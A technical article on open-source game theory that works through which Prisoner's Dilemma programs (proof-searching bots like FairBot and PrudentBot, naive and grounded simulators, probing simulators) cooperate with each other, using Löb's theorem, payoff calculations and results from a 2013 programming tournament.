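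They also described a flawed argument that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD's code is FairBot's code with C and D exchanged, so by symmetry the two should make opposite moves, and FairBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. The argument fails because exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof system. If the system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for instance, a proof about 0 may be slightly shorter than the matching proof about 1. For some values of k, one program's search could then succeed while the other's failed, and both would make the same move.

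Duclaux and colleagues (2026) made the shortcut work by designing a proof system, called S, in which the two moves are exactly interchangeable. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then has four steps.

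1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two move symbols throughout. The result is still a proof. The rules of logic apply to any symbol, the axioms of PA don't mention the moves, and the extra axiom turns into its other version. The length stays the same, so a statement has a proof within k symbols exactly when the exchanged statement does.
2. Exchanging the symbols in "FairBot cooperates with CUPOD" has to produce "CUPOD defects against FairBot". This would fail if the sentence referred to each program by a fixed code number, because the exchange would leave the number alone. S therefore refers to a program by an expression that contains the move symbols and rebuilds the program's code from them. Exchanging the symbols then yields the code of the mirror-image program.
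3. It follows that if both programs in a meeting are replaced by their mirror images, every search succeeds or fails as before, and both moves flip.
4. Suppose FairBot plays a and CUPOD plays b. Replacing both by their mirror images gives CUPOD against FairBot, with both moves flipped, so CUPOD now plays the opposite of a. But these are the same two programs, and CUPOD plays b. So b is the opposite of a.

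The outcome is therefore (C, D) or (D, C). Since S is sound, FairBot cannot be exploited, so the outcome must be (D, C). This holds for every k because no step requires estimating the length of a proof. If k is ten characters, for example, neither program finds a proof, so FairBot plays its default, D, and CUPOD plays its default, C.

The same argument applies when CIMCIC plays its mirror image, a program that defects if it proves that its defection implies the opponent's. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, so the outcome is again (D, C). The argument doesn't apply to CUPOD against CIMCIC, because they aren't mirror images, and the outcome of that pairing is an open question when proof length is limited.

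The proof is machine-checked, but it covers only S, whereas Critch and colleagues asked about a broad family of proof systems, most of which lack this symmetry. It also requires both programs to have the same budget. If FairBot's budget is ten characters and CUPOD's is enormous, CUPOD can prove that no text of ten characters is the proof FairBot needs, so it defects and the outcome is (D, D). If the budgets are reversed, CUPOD finds no proof and cooperates, FairBot proves that CUPOD cooperates, and the outcome is (C, C) (both outcomes derived).

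### Different programming languages and proof systems

A difference in programming language does not prevent cooperation. PA can describe programs in any language, so a FairBot in Python and a FairBot in C++ satisfy the same two formulas, □A → B and □B → A. Barasz and colleagues prove a more general result about "modal agents", programs whose moves depend only on which statements about moves are provable. FairBot, CUPOD, CIMCIC and PrudentBot are all modal agents. If PA proves that two opponents make the same move against every program, a modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot can make different moves against two such opponents, so it is not a modal agent.

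PA must *prove* that the two programs behave alike, and it isn't enough that they do. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, whose simplest member cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PA presumably is consistent, so in practice this program follows FairBot's rule. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that WaitFairBot ever cooperates. FairBot therefore defects against it, and the outcome is (D, D) (derived). Later members of the family require the consistency of PA+1, PA+2 and so on. According to Barasz and colleagues, who only sketch the proof, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any sufficiently late member.

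Two FairBots that use different proof systems can also cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that there is a common system for which Löb's theorem holds, both FairBots' systems prove everything it proves, and it can prove that they do. The derivation is then carried out in the common system. If that system proves mutual cooperation, both FairBots' systems prove it too, so line 5 still holds and Löb's theorem applies as before.

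Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, as long as both systems contain PA. One could use PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Other opponents can exploit the second FairBot, however, because its system is unsound. For example, a program that cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA will defect, but the second FairBot can prove from its false axiom that this program cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0 (derived).

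PrudentBot is more sensitive to such differences because of its second test. Suppose one PrudentBot uses PA and PA+1 for its two searches, and another uses PA+1 and PA+2. The second program defects against DefectBot because its first search, in PA+1, fails, but PA+1 cannot prove that this search fails. The first program's second test therefore fails, so it defects, and the outcome is (D, D) (derived). Using PA+2 or something stronger for the first program's second test could prevent this. Barasz and colleagues recommend a stronger system there because it lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs and does not make it exploitable.

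## Simulating programs against each other

A simulating program has to run its opponent to find out what it will do, whereas a FairBot can find out what another FairBot will do without running it. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, because a finished simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. When both programs simulate, however, the simulation may never finish, so their paper concentrates on programs that search for proofs.

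### Two naive simulators

Suppose both players submit a naive simulator, and call the programs N₁ and N₂. Player 1's turn then goes as follows.

| Call | Program that runs | Code it receives | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N₁ | N₂ | The result of call 2 |
| 2 | N₂ | N₁ | The result of call 3 |
| 3 | N₁ | N₂ | The result of call 4 |
| 4 | N₂ | N₁ | The result of call 5 |

Call 3 repeats call 1, and the table continues this way forever. Each call can return a move only after the call below it has returned, so no call can be the first to return, and none ever does. Player 2's turn gets stuck in the same way. On a real computer, each unfinished call takes up memory, so the run ends in an error when the memory is full.

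The argument doesn't require the two texts to match, so a naive simulator in Python and one in C++ also get stuck (derived). Two CliqueBots, by contrast, fail to cooperate only if their source code differs.

The score depends on the rule for programs that return nothing.

| Rule for a program with no output | Payoffs of two naive simulators |
|---|---|
| It counts as D | 1, 1 |
| It counts as C | 3, 3 |
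| Its author is paid as if it had cooperated, and the opponent as if it had defected | 0, 0 |
| The game excludes such pairs or gives them no payoff | None |

The third rule comes from a tournament that Alex Mennen ran in 2013 on the discussion site LessWrong. Under this rule, a program always does worse by failing to answer than by defecting, and it gains nothing by making its opponent hang rather than defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* instead leaves the payoffs undefined.

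The naive simulator does work when the players move in turn. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a version in which one player submits the naive simulator and the other, knowing this, then chooses a program. Because the naive simulator copies its opponent, the second player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. The regress arises only if the second player also chooses a simulator.

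### Two grounded simulators

Two grounded simulators cooperate even if their values of ε, ε₁ and ε₂, differ. The chance that a call to each program passes without either cooperating outright is (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). This is less than 1, so the chance that n such pairs of calls all pass shrinks to 0 as n grows, and the chain ends with probability 1. It always ends in C, because a grounded simulator has no instruction to defect and can only copy a D that came from some other kind of program. Randomness therefore affects how long the programs take but not the outcome, which is always (C, C).

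To find the average length of the chain, let E₁ be the expected number of calls when player 1's program runs first, and E₂ the expected number when player 2's does. Each program makes one call and then, unless it cooperates outright, hands over to the other:

```
E₁ = 1 + (1 − ε₁) E₂
E₂ = 1 + (1 − ε₂) E₁
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

E₁ = (2 − ε₁) / (ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂).

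When both programs use the same ε, this simplifies to the average of 1/ε calls given earlier. If one uses 0.05 and the other 0.01, the average is about 33 calls whichever goes first. That is about a third of the 100 calls needed when both use 0.01, so a program with a small ε finishes sooner when its opponent's ε is larger (derived).

One grounded simulator is enough to stop the regress. The naive simulator is a grounded simulator with ε = 0, so the formula also covers a match between the two. At ε = 0.05, the grounded simulator's turn takes 39 calls on average and the naive simulator's takes 40. The outcome is again (C, C), so among these programs the naive simulator fails only against other naive simulators (derived).

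The average number of calls is a poor guide to the risk of hitting a time limit. If both programs use the same ε, a run needs more than n calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05 and a referee that stops any run after 100 calls, a run hits the limit with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Each player's turn starts its own chain, so about 1.2% of meetings hit the limit at least once. At ε = 0.01, a single turn exceeds 100 calls about 37% of the time, and the limit would have to rise to about 510 calls to reduce this to 0.6%.

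Counting calls also assumes that each call takes about the same time, which is reasonable if the language has a built-in instruction for running code, like `eval` in Scheme. Without one, the program has to contain its own interpreter, and nested simulations become interpreters running other interpreters. If each level runs s times slower than the one above it, the average running time is finite only if s(1 − ε) is less than 1. At ε = 0.05, each level could be only about 5% slower than the last, but code run through a home-made interpreter is usually many times slower than code run directly. The average running time would then be infinite, even though every run would still end (derived). *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post that gives the grounded simulator in Python, lists potentially long run times among its weaknesses even with direct calls.

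### Why ε must not exceed 2/3

A larger ε makes the program faster but also easier to exploit. Suppose a program cooperates with the grounded simulator with probability q. The grounded simulator then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the program's expected payoff is:

(1 − q) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the last term is positive, so the program does best with q = 1 and gets 3. At exactly 2/3, the payoff is 3 for every q. Above 2/3, it does best by always defecting, which earns 3.4 at ε = 0.8.

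This is because defecting always gains 1, while it loses 3 only if the grounded simulator reacts, which happens with probability 1 − ε. The formula depends on the opposing program only through q, so it covers every program that halts. A program can't cooperate more often in the simulation than in the actual game, because it receives the same input both times. Two grounded simulators with ε of at most 2/3 are therefore a program equilibrium, as Oesterheld claimed when he proposed the program.

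The limit of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays R, mutual defection pays P and defecting on a cooperator pays T, then always defecting is no better than cooperating when

ε ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 4, this is 2/3, and raising T to 5 lowers it to 1/2. A participant in the discussion of the 2013 tournament had already used the same reasoning. He planned a program that would cooperate with a grounded simulator, then known as MimicBot, only if the simulator's probability of cooperating outright was at most 1/2, a limit based on that contest's payoffs.

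### Versions that choose their depth in advance

In a two-player game, the grounded simulator has only one opponent to simulate, so each run starts at most one more. With three players, each run would start two more with probability 1 − ε, or 2 − 2ε on average. This average exceeds one when ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* introduces programs that avoid this by deciding in advance how deep the simulation will go.

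1. The program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and calls this count T.
2. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move, which here is C.
3. Otherwise it runs both programs, including itself, at each of the steps 0 to T − 1. To place a run at an earlier step, it removes numbers from the start of the list before passing the list on.
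4. It then applies a rule to the resulting history of moves. Suppose the rule is to cooperate unless the opponent has defected.

In the shared version, both players' programs receive the same list, and each also has a private list. In the separate version, each program has only its own list and gives the simulated opponent a shortened copy of it.

Both versions can cooperate with the plain grounded simulator, even if the two programs use different values of ε (derived). Suppose the plain program uses the first number on its list for its own ε test and passes on the rest. At some point the list reaches a first number below both programs' ε, and either program returns C immediately if it starts there. A run that starts earlier only starts runs further along the list, and none of these go past that number. Working back from that number, the simulations in each run all return C, so the run returns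 C too, and the outcome is (C, C).

Against the shared version, however, the plain program might take its ε test from its private list instead. When the shared version runs a program that reads its private list, it gets a marker instead of a move, which allows the rule to punish players who randomise in private. If the rule treats the marker as a defection, the shared version cooperates with the plain grounded simulator only when T is 0, which happens with probability ε. The plain program usually copies the resulting defection. With ε at 0.05 for both, the shared version gets about 1.24 and the plain program about 1.05, although each would get 3 against its own copy (derived).

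A rule that ignores the marker would restore (C, C) here, but an opponent could then read one private number it doesn't need and defect every time undetected.

The new programs also take a lot of computation if they are written naively. A run at step T starts two runs at each of the T earlier steps, and these start more, for a total of 3ᵀ including the original run. With ε at 0.05, the average T is 19, and 3¹⁹ is more than a billion. The average number of runs is infinite unless ε is above 2/3, which is exactly where defecting against the program starts to give a higher payoff than cooperating (derived). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by storing results, since most of the runs are duplicates. Each program then runs only once at each step, which takes 39 runs on average at ε = 0.05.

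Neither version improves on the plain grounded simulator's 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both can use rules that look further back than the last move. In some games, an opponent can exploit the separate version by defecting at random in a way that its simulations catch no more often than the defections occur. This tactic gains the opponent nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. The paper proves that the separate version can sustain cooperation in every game whose payoffs, like these, split into one part for each player's move.

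### Probing simulators

Probing simulators avoid the regress altogether, because their test programs are fixed. Two of those that met CliqueBot make a single test:

```
TitForTatBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CooperateBot)

DBot(opponent):
    if opponent(DefectBot) = C: return D
    return C
```

The other two, OBot and EBot, combine several tests.

Probing simulators halt when they meet each other because each one tests its opponent against a simpler program, and the chain of simulations ends at a program that ignores its input. When TitForTatBot meets DBot, for example, it runs DBot on CooperateBot. DBot runs CooperateBot on DefectBot, gets C and returns D, so TitForTatBot defects. To choose its own move, DBot runs TitForTatBot on DefectBot. TitForTatBot runs DefectBot on CooperateBot, gets D and returns D, so DBot cooperates.

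The same method gives the other cells, with the row program's move first (derived).

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TitForTatBot** | (C, C) | (D, D) | (C, C) | (D, C) |
| **DBot** | (D, C) | (C, D) | (C, D) | (D, D) |

DBot has the worst row in the table. Its test is meant to punish programs that cooperate with DefectBot, but DBot is one of those programs, so it defects against its own copy. An entrant in the 2013 tournament noticed that his program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, took this as a bad sign, and submitted it anyway.

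TitForTatBot and EBot each cooperate with their own copies. When they play each other, EBot cooperates but TitForTatBot defects, because EBot defects against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot therefore gets 4 and EBot gets 0. The two policies prevent mutual cooperation even though each is reasonable on its own. EBot earns an extra point by defecting against CooperateBot, and it seems fair for TitForTatBot to defect against programs that take advantage of a cooperator.

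A program with only two tests shows how this can happen:

```
TwoTestBot(opponent):
    if opponent(DefectBot) = D and opponent(TitForTatBot) = C:
        return C
    return D
```

CooperateBot fails the test against DefectBot, so TwoTestBot defects against it. TitForTatBot passes both tests, so TwoTestBot cooperates with it. TwoTestBot also passes both tests, since it defects against DefectBot and cooperates with TitForTatBot, so copies of it cooperate with each other. But TitForTatBot defects against TwoTestBot, because it runs TwoTestBot on CooperateBot and the result is D (derived).

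Adding more tests doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that a probing simulator never runs its opponent on the probing simulator's own code. It learns how the opponent treats other programs and has to guess the rest. This makes every probing simulator that cooperates with anything exploitable (derived). Let P be a probing simulator whose tests don't include P itself, and let Y be a program with which P cooperates. An attacker can submit this:

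```
Attacker(opponent):
    if opponent's code = P's code: return D
    return Y(opponent)
```

The attacker makes the same moves as Y in every test, so P cooperates. But the attacker defects against P itself and gets 4. Two TitForTatBots are therefore not an equilibrium, since either player could gain by switching to a program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against TitForTatBot. To detect the attacker, P would have to run it on P's own code, which would bring back the regress.

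Probing simulators do fairly well against the grounded simulator, as the following payoffs for ε = 0.05 show (derived).

| Opponent | Chance that it cooperates | Opponent's payoff | Grounded simulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DBot | 1 − ε | 2.91 | 2.90 |
| TwoTestBot | 1 − ε | 2.91 | 2.90 |

The grounded simulator always cooperates with CooperateBot, so it always passes TitForTatBot's test. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it sometimes fails the tests of DBot and TwoTestBot. When it fails DBot's test, DBot defects, but the grounded simulator may still cooperate, because the DBot it simulates runs a separate test with fresh random numbers. Overall, the grounded simulator cooperates with DBot with probability 1 − ε + ε².

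The results for OBot and EBot depend on which tests they run. A test can go wrong by chance only if it uses a program that may defect on the grounded simulator. Against CooperateBot, DefectBot and TitForTatBot, the grounded simulator makes the same moves as TitForTatBot, except that it occasionally cooperates outright with DefectBot. So a program that tests its opponent only against these three treats the grounded simulator and TitForTatBot the same unless that exception occurs.

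The naive simulator makes no exceptions, so it gets (C, C) against TitForTatBot, DBot and TwoTestBot (derived). DBot therefore cooperates with a program that simulates it but not with a copy of itself.

### The 2013 tournament

Mennen's tournament tested several of these ideas. Entrants wrote programs in the language Scheme, and each program played every other program once but not its own copy. A program had ten seconds to return C or D. Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries. The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39 points with a program that defected about 80% of the time.

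Each pair met only once, so luck had a large effect on the scores. Three entrants submitted identical programs that always cooperated, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader then reran the whole tournament 100 times and published the average scores.

| Entrant | Program | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Waits nine seconds and defects, except against programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
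| selbram | Simulator with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, mostly defects | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulator that defects if the opponent's code changes length | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Random, even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| HonoreDB | Tests the opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, then may simulate it | 23 | 26.43 |
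| Three entrants | Always cooperate | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

Simulators do poorly against random programs, because the simulated move and the real one are separate draws. Against a program that cooperates half the time, a grounded simulator with ε = 0.05 averages 1.98 with the payoffs used here, while DefectBot averages 2.5 (derived). One commenter suggested running the opponent ten times and treating mixed results as a sign of randomness. But if both programs did this, they would start many new runs at every level, and the number of runs would explode as it does with three players.

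The simulator that came second in the repeat is also weak evidence in favour of simulation. Its author, selbram, had added a check that the opponent could reproduce its own source code properly, so that the program would defect against opponents that didn't really simulate. He expected it to meet many simulators and cooperate with them, but in the original run it defected in every game. Nearly all the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with DefectBot, so it probably scored about as well as DefectBot would have.

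An opponent can exploit a time limit against simulators, as Quinn's program did. Any program that ran it twice needed 18 seconds, exceeded the ten-second limit and got 0, while Quinn's program still got 1 for defecting. HonoreDB's program, which began with two test runs, timed out this way. A grounded simulator runs its opponent only once, so it could have finished just in time to copy the defection (derived).

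Some simulators failed for more ordinary reasons. The entrant nshepperd wrote his own version of `eval` for running opponents, but his program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `eval` in the standard way, so it failed against other programs that tried to simulate. Another entry looked for keywords and cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained the word "quine".

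The results are weak evidence about which design is best. Nearly a fifth of the entries moved at random, and only a few simulated their opponents with any success, so simulators had few chances to cooperate with each other. Programs also got no credit for cooperating with their own copies. Several commenters objected that a prize for the highest score changes the game, because a player can then benefit from lowering a rival's score. Quinn said he added the nine-second delay to lower rivals' scores, though it never directly earned his program an extra point.

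## Simulating programs against proof-searching programs

Two naive simulators never return a move, because each run starts another. This doesn't happen when a simulator meets a proof-searching program, because the opponent only searches for a proof about the simulator's code and doesn't run it. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that the grounded simulator cooperates with FairBot and CIMCIC, and with PrudentBot if θ is low enough. The proof searches below have no length limit, except where a budget or time limit appears.

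### FairBot

Let F be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded simulator" and G be "the grounded simulator cooperates with FairBot". PA proves every line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □G → F | Definition of FairBot |
| 2 | F → G | The simulator returns C outright or copies FairBot's C |
| 3 | □G → G | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G | Löb's theorem |

PA proves G, so FairBot finds a proof and cooperates. The simulator then cooperates whether or not it runs FairBot, so the outcome is (C, C).

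This derivation is shorter than the one for two FairBots because line 2 contains no □, since a simulator responds to its opponent's actual cooperation rather than to a proof of it. The derivation still needs Löb's theorem because FairBot's move depends on what PA proves about the simulator, and the simulator's move depends on FairBot's.

Oesterheld explains the result by comparing the grounded simulator to a copy of its opponent. When a deterministic program meets a copy of itself, both make the same move, which rules out (C, D) and (D, C). The grounded simulator has nearly the same effect because it copies its opponent's move, even if their code is completely different. The exception is that it still cooperates with probability ε when its opponent defects.

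G concerns a program that uses random numbers, whereas PA only proves statements about whole numbers. In the 2022 note, the random bits are part of the program's input, so a proof in PA can cover them case by case. At ε = 1/8, the simulator's first three bits can form eight patterns, and G means that the simulator returns C for all eight. PA can prove line 2 from two cases. If the bits are 000, the simulator returns C. Otherwise it returns FairBot's move, which line 2 assumes is C. The proof doesn't have to describe the rest of the infinite string, because neither program reads it. Some other facts about the grounded simulator, such as that two copies halt with probability 1, are harder to express in PA, but these pairings don't depend on them.

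### The naive simulator

None of these steps depends on the value of ε. If ε is 0, the first case in the proof of line 2 disappears and the second is enough. A grounded simulator with ε = 0 is the naive simulator, so the naive simulator also cooperates with FairBot (derived). The simulator runs FairBot on the simulator's code, FairBot finds the proof and returns C, and the simulator copies the C. FairBot then repeats the same search to choose its own move and returns C again.

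Oesterheld's main theorem is limited to ε above 0 because it also covers two copies of the simulator playing each other, and they never halt at ε = 0. The derivation still works when ε is above 2/3, but then the player who submits FairBot would do better to submit DefectBot.

A program that decides only from what PA can prove about the two moves in the current meeting makes the same move against the naive simulator as against its own copy. This is because PA proves in both cases that the two moves are equal (derived). FairBot and CIMCIC therefore cooperate with the naive simulator, while CUPOD and DIMCID defect against it.

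### CIMCIC

CIMCIC searches for a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, the grounded simulator cooperates". This is line 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, and PA proves it directly from the simulator's code. CIMCIC therefore cooperates, and so does the simulator, giving (C, C). This derivation doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the statement is true whatever CIMCIC does.

Oesterheld used this pairing to explain the compatibility result in the interview with Filan. Filan then wondered about a program, W, that cooperates if it finds a proof of the converse, "if my opponent cooperates, I cooperate". Oesterheld thought that W's behaviour would be harder to work out and that nobody would submit it. Löb's theorem implies that W cooperates with every program (derived). If PA proves that W cooperates, it also proves "if the opponent cooperates, W cooperates", because an implication holds whenever its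 second half is true. W would find that proof and cooperate. So a proof that W cooperates would make W cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. W therefore cooperates even with DefectBot and gets 0 against it.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot's second test, in its threshold form, requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The grounded simulator defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes the test if and only if θ ≤ 1 − ε.

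If θ is at most 1 − ε, the simulator passes the second test. PA can prove this without assuming its own consistency, because the simulator's defection comes from running DefectBot and not from a failed proof search. Once the simulator has passed, PrudentBot follows the same rule as FairBot, so lines 1 to 4 apply with PrudentBot in FairBot's place, and the outcome is (C, C).

If θ is greater than 1 − ε, PrudentBot would cooperate only if PA+1 proved a false statement about a simple calculation, which it cannot do if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the expected payoffs are 1 + 3ε for PrudentBot and 1 − ε for the simulator, the same as when the simulator meets DefectBot.

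| ε | θ | Chance that the simulator defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot's payoff | Simulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first row is a borderline case on which a published proposition and its proof disagree. Proposition 10 in Oesterheld's note states that PrudentBot defects if θ ≥ 1 − ε, which includes θ = 0.90 here. But its proof derives defection only for θ > 1 − ε, and cooperation for θ ≤ 1 − ε. The proof is right, because PrudentBot's code requires a probability of *at least* θ, and 0.90 meets a threshold of 0.90. The note's main theorem also uses θ ≤ 1 − ε. Proposition 10 would be correct if PrudentBot required a probability greater than θ. One line of the proof writes the test that way, which may be the source of the error.

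The borderline case is unreliable because a tiny change in ε reverses the outcome. A program cannot produce a probability of exactly 0.1 from a fixed number of random bits. With ten bits, the nearest choices are 102/1024 and 103/1024. At ε = 102/1024, the simulator defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9004 and PrudentBot cooperates. At ε = 103/1024, it defects with probability 0.8994 and PrudentBot defects (derived).

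The strict form of PrudentBot requires certainty that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which is the same as setting θ to 1. It defects against every grounded simulator, however small ε is, because the random cooperation that lets two grounded simulators halt also gives each of them some chance of cooperating with DefectBot. The naive simulator passes the test because it always copies DefectBot's defection, and PA proves that it does. The outcome for strict PrudentBot and the naive simulator is therefore (C, C) (derived).

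Changing either program could fix this. Lowering PrudentBot's θ to 1/3 would admit every grounded simulator with ε up to 2/3. No opponent can exploit PrudentBot at any threshold, because it still requires a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. CooperateBot would still fail the test because it never defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot would lose only the chance to exploit programs that defect against DefectBot some of the time and would have cooperated with PrudentBot anyway (derived). PrudentBots with different thresholds also cooperate with each other, since each is certain to defect against DefectBot.

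A grounded simulator could avoid any chance of cooperating with DefectBot by first checking whether its opponent ignores the code it receives, and defecting if so. Oesterheld mentions this check in the interview with Filan. He has CooperateBot in mind, but the check also detects DefectBot, so a simulator that used it would pass even the strict test. However, the simulator would also defect against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot would defect against the simulator. Checking only for programs that both ignore their input and defect would avoid this (derived).

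### Programs that defect only on proof

Randomness helps a simulating program against CUPOD, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. CUPOD defects against the naive simulator, as it does against its own copy. Let N be "the naive simulator defects against CUPOD". If PA proves N, CUPOD defects and the simulator copies it, so □N → N, and N follows by Löb's theorem. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each.

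This argument fails against the grounded simulator. For one pattern of random bits, the simulator cooperates whatever CUPOD does, so the statement that it defects on every pattern is false. PA therefore has no proof of that statement, and CUPOD cooperates. The simulator cooperates too, and each gets 3 (derived). The same reasoning applies to the mirror image of CIMCIC, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's.

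The proof-searching program's move comes first in the following table. "Mixed" means that the simulator cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. The entries for the naive simulator and for the last three rows are derived.

| | Its own copy | Naive simulator | Grounded simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| PrudentBot, θ ≤ 1 − ε | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) |
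| PrudentBot, strict | (C, C) | (C, C) | (D, mixed) |
| CUPOD | (D, D) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC's mirror image | (D, D) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| DIMCID | (D, D) | (D, D) | (D, mixed) |

The first two columns match in every row. The grounded simulator's column differs from them in rows where a program's move depends on whether the simulator is certain to defect, either against DefectBot or against the program itself.

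### TitForTatBot

TitForTatBot plays whatever move its opponent plays against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot returns C. PA can also verify that FairBot finds this proof, so it proves that TitForTatBot will cooperate with FairBot. FairBot finds that proof too and cooperates, so the outcome is (C, C). CIMCIC reaches (C, C) with TitForTatBot in the same way, and Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked both results for large enough budgets. Neither result needs Löb's theorem, because TitForTatBot's move depends on its opponent's move against CooperateBot, not on the opponent's move against TitForTatBot.

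Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot therefore gets D when it runs PrudentBot on CooperateBot, and defects. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that TitForTatBot cooperates. No such proof exists because the statement is false, so PrudentBot also defects and the outcome is (D, D).

TitForTatBot passes PrudentBot's test against DefectBot, and the two fail to cooperate only because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. TwoTestBot also defects against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with TitForTatBot and gets 0. PrudentBot gets 1 because it also checks how its opponent will treat it. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains one point against CooperateBot and loses two against TitForTatBot. If these were the only two opponents, PrudentBot would do better than FairBot only if CooperateBot were more than twice as common as TitForTatBot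 (derived).

OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so each pairing with OBot ends in (D, D). DBot and EBot cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot's move depends on whether it can prove within its budget that a proof search fails.

### The cost of running a proof search

The results so far assume that each program has as much time as it needs. FairBot can reason about the simulator without running it, but the simulator has to run FairBot's whole proof search. When two grounded simulators meet at ε = 0.05, each turn takes 20 calls on average, and each call takes almost no computation. Against FairBot, the simulator makes at most one call, but that call may never finish in practice.

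Suppose FairBot tries every text of up to 100 symbols in an alphabet of 20, which is more than 10¹³⁰ texts. A computer that checked a billion billion per second would need over 10¹¹¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Even 100 symbols may be too few, because in the system of Duclaux and colleagues a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and this statement has to name both programs.

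A better search could try promising proofs first. FairBot might store the argument in lines 1 to 4 as a template and fill in the details for any opponent that is visibly a simulator. It would then find its proof almost at once, and so would the simulated FairBot. This helps only when a proof exists, because FairBot generally has to go through every text to conclude that there is none. A defection can therefore take far longer to simulate than a cooperation (derived).

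If proofs have no length limit, a failed search never ends. Simulating FairBot still returns an answer, because FairBot's search succeeds. But a simulated strict PrudentBot would search forever for a proof that the simulator is certain to defect against DefectBot. The defection recorded for that pairing therefore requires either a limit on the proof search or the convention of Barasz and colleagues, which treats the programs as formulas that never have to run (derived).

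Simulators that choose their depth in advance and cooperate unless the opponent has defected also cooperate with FairBot, because line 2 still holds for them. But a simulator that draws depth T and stores no results runs FairBot 2ᵀ − 1 times, which is more than half a million at T = 19, the average depth when ε is 0.05. Storing the result for each step reduces this to T runs (derived).

Oesterheld suggested in the interview with Filan that a good compiler could save computation when two grounded simulators meet. It could detect that the programs will only keep calling each other until one cooperates, and return C without making the calls. To do the same against FairBot, the compiler would have to detect that FairBot's proof search succeeds, which requires the Löb argument. The simulator would then be partly a proof-searching program itself (derived).

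### When the simulator runs out of time

A practical simulator needs a time limit and a move to play when the limit expires. The cautious choice is to defect:

```
TimedSimulator(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    run opponent(TimedSimulator) for at most n steps
    if it returned a move: return that move
    return D
```

Suppose FairBot needs more than n steps against this program. FairBot receives the same input in the simulation as on its own turn, so the simulated run also takes more than n steps. The simulator cuts it off and defects, unless it has already cooperated outright, which happens with probability ε. The statement "the timed simulator cooperates" is therefore false, so FairBot cannot find a proof of it and defects. At ε = 0.05, the expected payoffs are 1.15 for FairBot and 0.95 for the simulator. If ε is 0, the outcome is (D, D) (derived).

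A simulator that times out can't exploit FairBot, because the time limit is part of the code that FairBot analyzes. The two programs cooperate only if FairBot finds its proof within n steps. Any later proof would show that the simulator cooperates when it doesn't, which soundness rules out. Letting FairBot search longer doesn't help once the simulator has timed out (derived).

If the simulator instead cooperates when its time runs out, the original argument works for every n. Whenever FairBot cooperates, the simulator either copies the C or reaches the limit and returns C, so line 2 holds and the outcome is (C, C) (derived). But an idling opponent can exploit this fallback.

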